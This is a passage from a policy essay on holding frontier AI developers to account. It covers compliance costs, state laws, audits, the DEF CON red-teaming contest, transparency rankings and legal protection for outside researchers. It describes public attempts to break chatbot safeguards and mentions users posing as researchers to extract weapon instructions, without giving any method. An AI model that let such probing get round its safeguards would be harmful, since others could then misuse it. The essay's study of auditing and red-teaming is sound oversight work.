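Reliable figures on the cost of complying with these laws are scarce, but it can be compared with the cost of reaching their thresholds. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training in 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $140 million. A company that can pay this can afford to write a framework and report incidents, particularly as most of the leading developers already had frameworks. Testing well costs more, but the laws are meant for developers that would otherwise skip it to save money.

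By the same calculation, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and newer chips lower that further. A well-funded start-up can exceed it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to delay the Act by two years. The Commission kept to its timetable for models. If the price of computing keeps falling, the Commission will have to raise the threshold or supervise many more firms with a small staff.

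California's revenue test deals with the problem by sparing small developers most of the duties. Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor one of what its model can do. Under the test, a well-funded laboratory with no sales doesn't have to publish a framework, which is the same gap as in the FRONTIER Act.

The worry about rigidity is more convincing. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, similarly argues that a law should first produce evidence, because governments that act early may lock in bad policies and those that wait may act too late. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident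 reports, so they know the subject well but aren't disinterested.

This is a sound argument for flexible standards, but it depends on someone checking the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The AI Office can inspect models itself, which is a large advantage if it has enough staff.

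Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in every state. So far the differences are small. A developer that can report an incident in New York within 72 hours can also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline, though it must be ready to report to California within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The complaint will get stronger if state laws diverge. On the first day of California's new session in December 2026, legislators introduced bills on self-improving AI and on independent oversight of frontier developers, and both go well beyond anything in New York's law.

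## Independent audits and public transparency rankings

California can fine a company that ignores its own safety framework, but the state has no routine way of finding out when that happens. Audits are meant to fill this kind of gap. An audit needs a standard to check the company against, access to the evidence, an auditor independent enough to report bad news, and somebody to act on the result. In 2023 a US government agency asked how AI audits should work. Outside scrutiny that year also included a public hacking contest, a ranking of developers' openness and a city law that made some audits compulsory, but each of these three lacked at least one of the four requirements.

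### The Commerce Department's inquiry

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI companies to account. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals, and an employee read every one. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) set out the agency's conclusions in March 2024.

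The NTIA report describes accountability as a chain in which companies provide information about a system, independent evaluators test it, and then regulators, courts or customers act on the findings. An audit should cover whether the system does what the company claims, whether its risks are acceptably low, where its data came from, and whether it has been reviewed by someone with real authority who did not build it.

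An auditor can check a company's claims without an outside standard, because the claims are the standard. The audits under the September 2026 accord are close to this kind of check. But deciding whether a risk is acceptably low requires a standard the company did not write, and none existed for frontier models.

Most of the report's eight recommendations concerned guidance and support, such as training more auditors and giving evaluators data and computing power. The strongest was that federal agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk AI, in some cases before release. Congress has not passed a general requirement of this kind.

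Businesses objected to the cost of audits, which the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" each. That is a lot for a small firm, but a $500,000 audit would add less than 0.4% to the roughly $140 million it takes to train a model at California's threshold. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who preferred voluntary frameworks and wanted firms to spend their money on engineers instead of "auditors and lawyers". Voluntary frameworks are easier to adapt, but the companies' record on the White House commitments weighs against relying on such frameworks alone.

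A shortage of auditors is the harder problem. The research organisation GovAI told NTIA that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models. Goodman acknowledged that looser rules on independence would bring in more auditors but might make their audits less effective.

### The hacking contest at DEF CON

On 4 May 2023, the day Vice President Harris met the four chief executives, the White House announced that several developers would let the public attack their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas that August. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, an account from the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called the exercise the first public event of its kind.

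AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the contest. Their press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reported 2,244 participants, who averaged about 74 messages each. Participants tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, which also lists the White House and several technology companies as sponsors. The tasks covered false information, privacy and harm to society. One student got a chatbot to agree that 9 + 10 = 21.

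CyberScoop reported that the DEF CON hacking contest exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards. Crouse's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) reports that the organisers gave their results to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. They published a fuller report in 2024, and its summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The companies do not appear to have published what they fixed as a result, so it is hard to know whether the contest made their models safer.

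The event lacked most of what an audit needs. The companies gave access to their models for one weekend, but there was no pass mark and nobody was responsible for following up. Fifty minutes is enough time to get a chatbot to make arithmetic mistakes, but not to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon. The results also can't be used to estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the contestants were trying to make them fail.

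But the event was also meant to bring more people, and different kinds of people, into red-teaming. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence and helped organise the contest, argued in ITPro Today that the public brings a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team. This is plausible, particularly for harms such as bias, which security specialists may not notice.

The organisers improved the design a year later. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, contestants at the follow-up event had to find flaws that the model card had left out. This made the exercise more like an audit of the developer's claims about the model.

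### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023 a group of university researchers published a ranking that needed no inside access to the companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers of foundation models, general-purpose models that other products build on, by what they told the public. Of its 100 indicators, 32 covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 covered the model itself, including its risks; and 35 covered how the company distributes it and what happens when people use it.

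The researchers collected each company's published information, scored it and let the company dispute the result. The average was 37 out of 100, and Meta came first with 54. For 82 of the indicators, at least one company published the required information, so companies could clearly have published most of what was missing.

In May 2024 the average rose to 58. The researchers had changed their method and asked companies to submit reports, which could include unpublished information. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 of the 19 developers contacted submitted reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

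This is better evidence of outside influence than there is for most of the White House promises, because the researchers could see what companies published in response to their request. But the new average left out developers that declined to submit a report, and those were probably less open than the rest.

The average then fell to 40.7 in the third edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies, six of which had not prepared a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. They also replaced many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which shared last place with 14 points. The six developers that appear in all three editions give a fairer comparison:

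| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Published average for all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The six companies' average fell by about 11 points, while the published average fell by 17. More than a third of the published drop therefore came from the change in which companies the researchers scored. An unknown part of the rest came from the new indicators.

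Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded from the averages that AI companies had become less transparent. That is probably right, but the averages exaggerate the size of the decline.

The 2025 edition found companies most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models. They often published test results but not enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the test questions will seem more capable than it is.

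A ranking hurts companies only through their reputation. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggested that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did better, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

Openness is also different from safety and from keeping promises. IBM scored 95 on the 2025 index, the highest score in the index's history, but 53% in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. OpenAI came first in that study but scored 35 on the index. The two projects used different criteria and dates, so both results can be right, but a company can advertise whichever ranking favors it.

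### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. It places no duties on the developers of those tools or of frontier models. It is still useful evidence because, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

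An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which a tool selects people in one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Suppose a tool passes 100 of 200 men and 57 of 150 women:

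- selection rate for men: 100 / 200 = 50%
- selection rate for women: 57 / 150 = 38%
- impact ratio for women: 38 / 50 = 0.76

Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that should be investigated. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer would only have to publish the 0.76 ratio. It could keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

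The ratio can also hide problems when an auditor combines different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between the ratio for a single position and the ratio for all positions together. An invented example shows why it should:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 for women |
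| Job B | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 for men |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined figure looks perfect, but the tool fails the rule of thumb for both jobs.

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had posted both.

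The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their tool, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit report breaks the law.

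The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a strong reason to withhold an audit with a low ratio, because it could help an applicant sue them. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

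Another weakness was that auditors usually can't examine the model or its training data, because most employers rent their tools from software companies. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rules and do quite different work. By November 2024, a study led by Gerchick (2025) had found 44 published reports citywide, covering 116 audits.

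The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City staff found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The enforcing department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

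The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they comply with the department's rules. Both law firms advise businesses on compliance, so they have some incentive to make enforcement sound imminent. Levine has emphasised using existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, but it is too early to tell whether his approach will revive the audit law.

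A law on frontier models could avoid some of these faults. A regulator can more easily find out which companies train the largest models than how much weight an employer gives a score. But a developer that has to publish its audits would face the same temptation as a New York employer, because a damaging audit could be used in court. The FRONTIER Act's direct reports to the government would help with this.

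### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The six companies that signed the 2026 accord agreed to engage outside auditors by 31 December. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks, or review controls that it helped to design. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, publish their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. Her objection is sound, although her firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules.

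Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, sometimes with terrible results. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. The act also makes a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and it created a board that inspects audit firms.

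The accord adopts the board committee but has no equivalent of the other rules. Its timetable also works against independence. The companies are due to engage auditors a month before the target date for the committee's first meeting, so managers will probably choose many of the first auditors. A company could correct this by letting the committee confirm or replace the auditor in January.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories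 they audited polluted less afterwards.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Pollution auditors can also compare a physical reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed measure of whether a frontier model is safe. Still, the six companies could easily afford to pay into a shared fund. It would be harder to decide who assigns the auditors. The White House task force could do it, but its leaders answer to a president who is close to several of the companies. There are also so few qualified auditors that random assignment might often pick one that has worked for the company before.

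The EU already has a rule for that last problem for online platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to have a yearly independent audit, and Goodman notes that the auditor's independence depends partly on what other services it sold the platform in the previous twelve months. A similar rule for AI would be simple to write. It would exclude some of the best-informed firms from auditing at first, but would give new ones a reason to enter the market.

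### Researchers whom no company invited

Outside researchers often find problems without a contract, an invitation or a fee. This makes them independent but exposes them to legal risk. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. The company can close a researcher's account, perhaps mid-study. It might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, or under a section of copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks.

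The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the hacking law. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and research on bias or false information may not count as security research. According to research Goodman cites, fear of legal trouble or corporate retaliation can weaken an audit.

In March 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre, who also works on the transparency index, proposed a safe harbour, and hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting it. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers acted in good faith and followed rules on disclosing what they found. An independent body could help decide who qualified. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from the ban on bypassing technical locks, partly because it thought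 most of the researchers' difficulties had other causes.

Companies reasonably worry that such promises could make them leave a dangerous account open while they find out whether its user is really a researcher. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon can claim to be one, and the messages may look the same. Vetting researchers beforehand would solve much of this problem, but it would favour people at well-known universities over the amateurs who did so much of the work at DEF CON. For less dangerous subjects, such as bias or invented facts, there is little reason to require vetting.

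Invited testers have fewer legal worries, but Goodman warned that red-teamers who have to sign non-disclosure agreements can share less of what they find with the public. A safe harbour would therefore be most valuable for researchers who want to publish results that a company would prefer to keep private.
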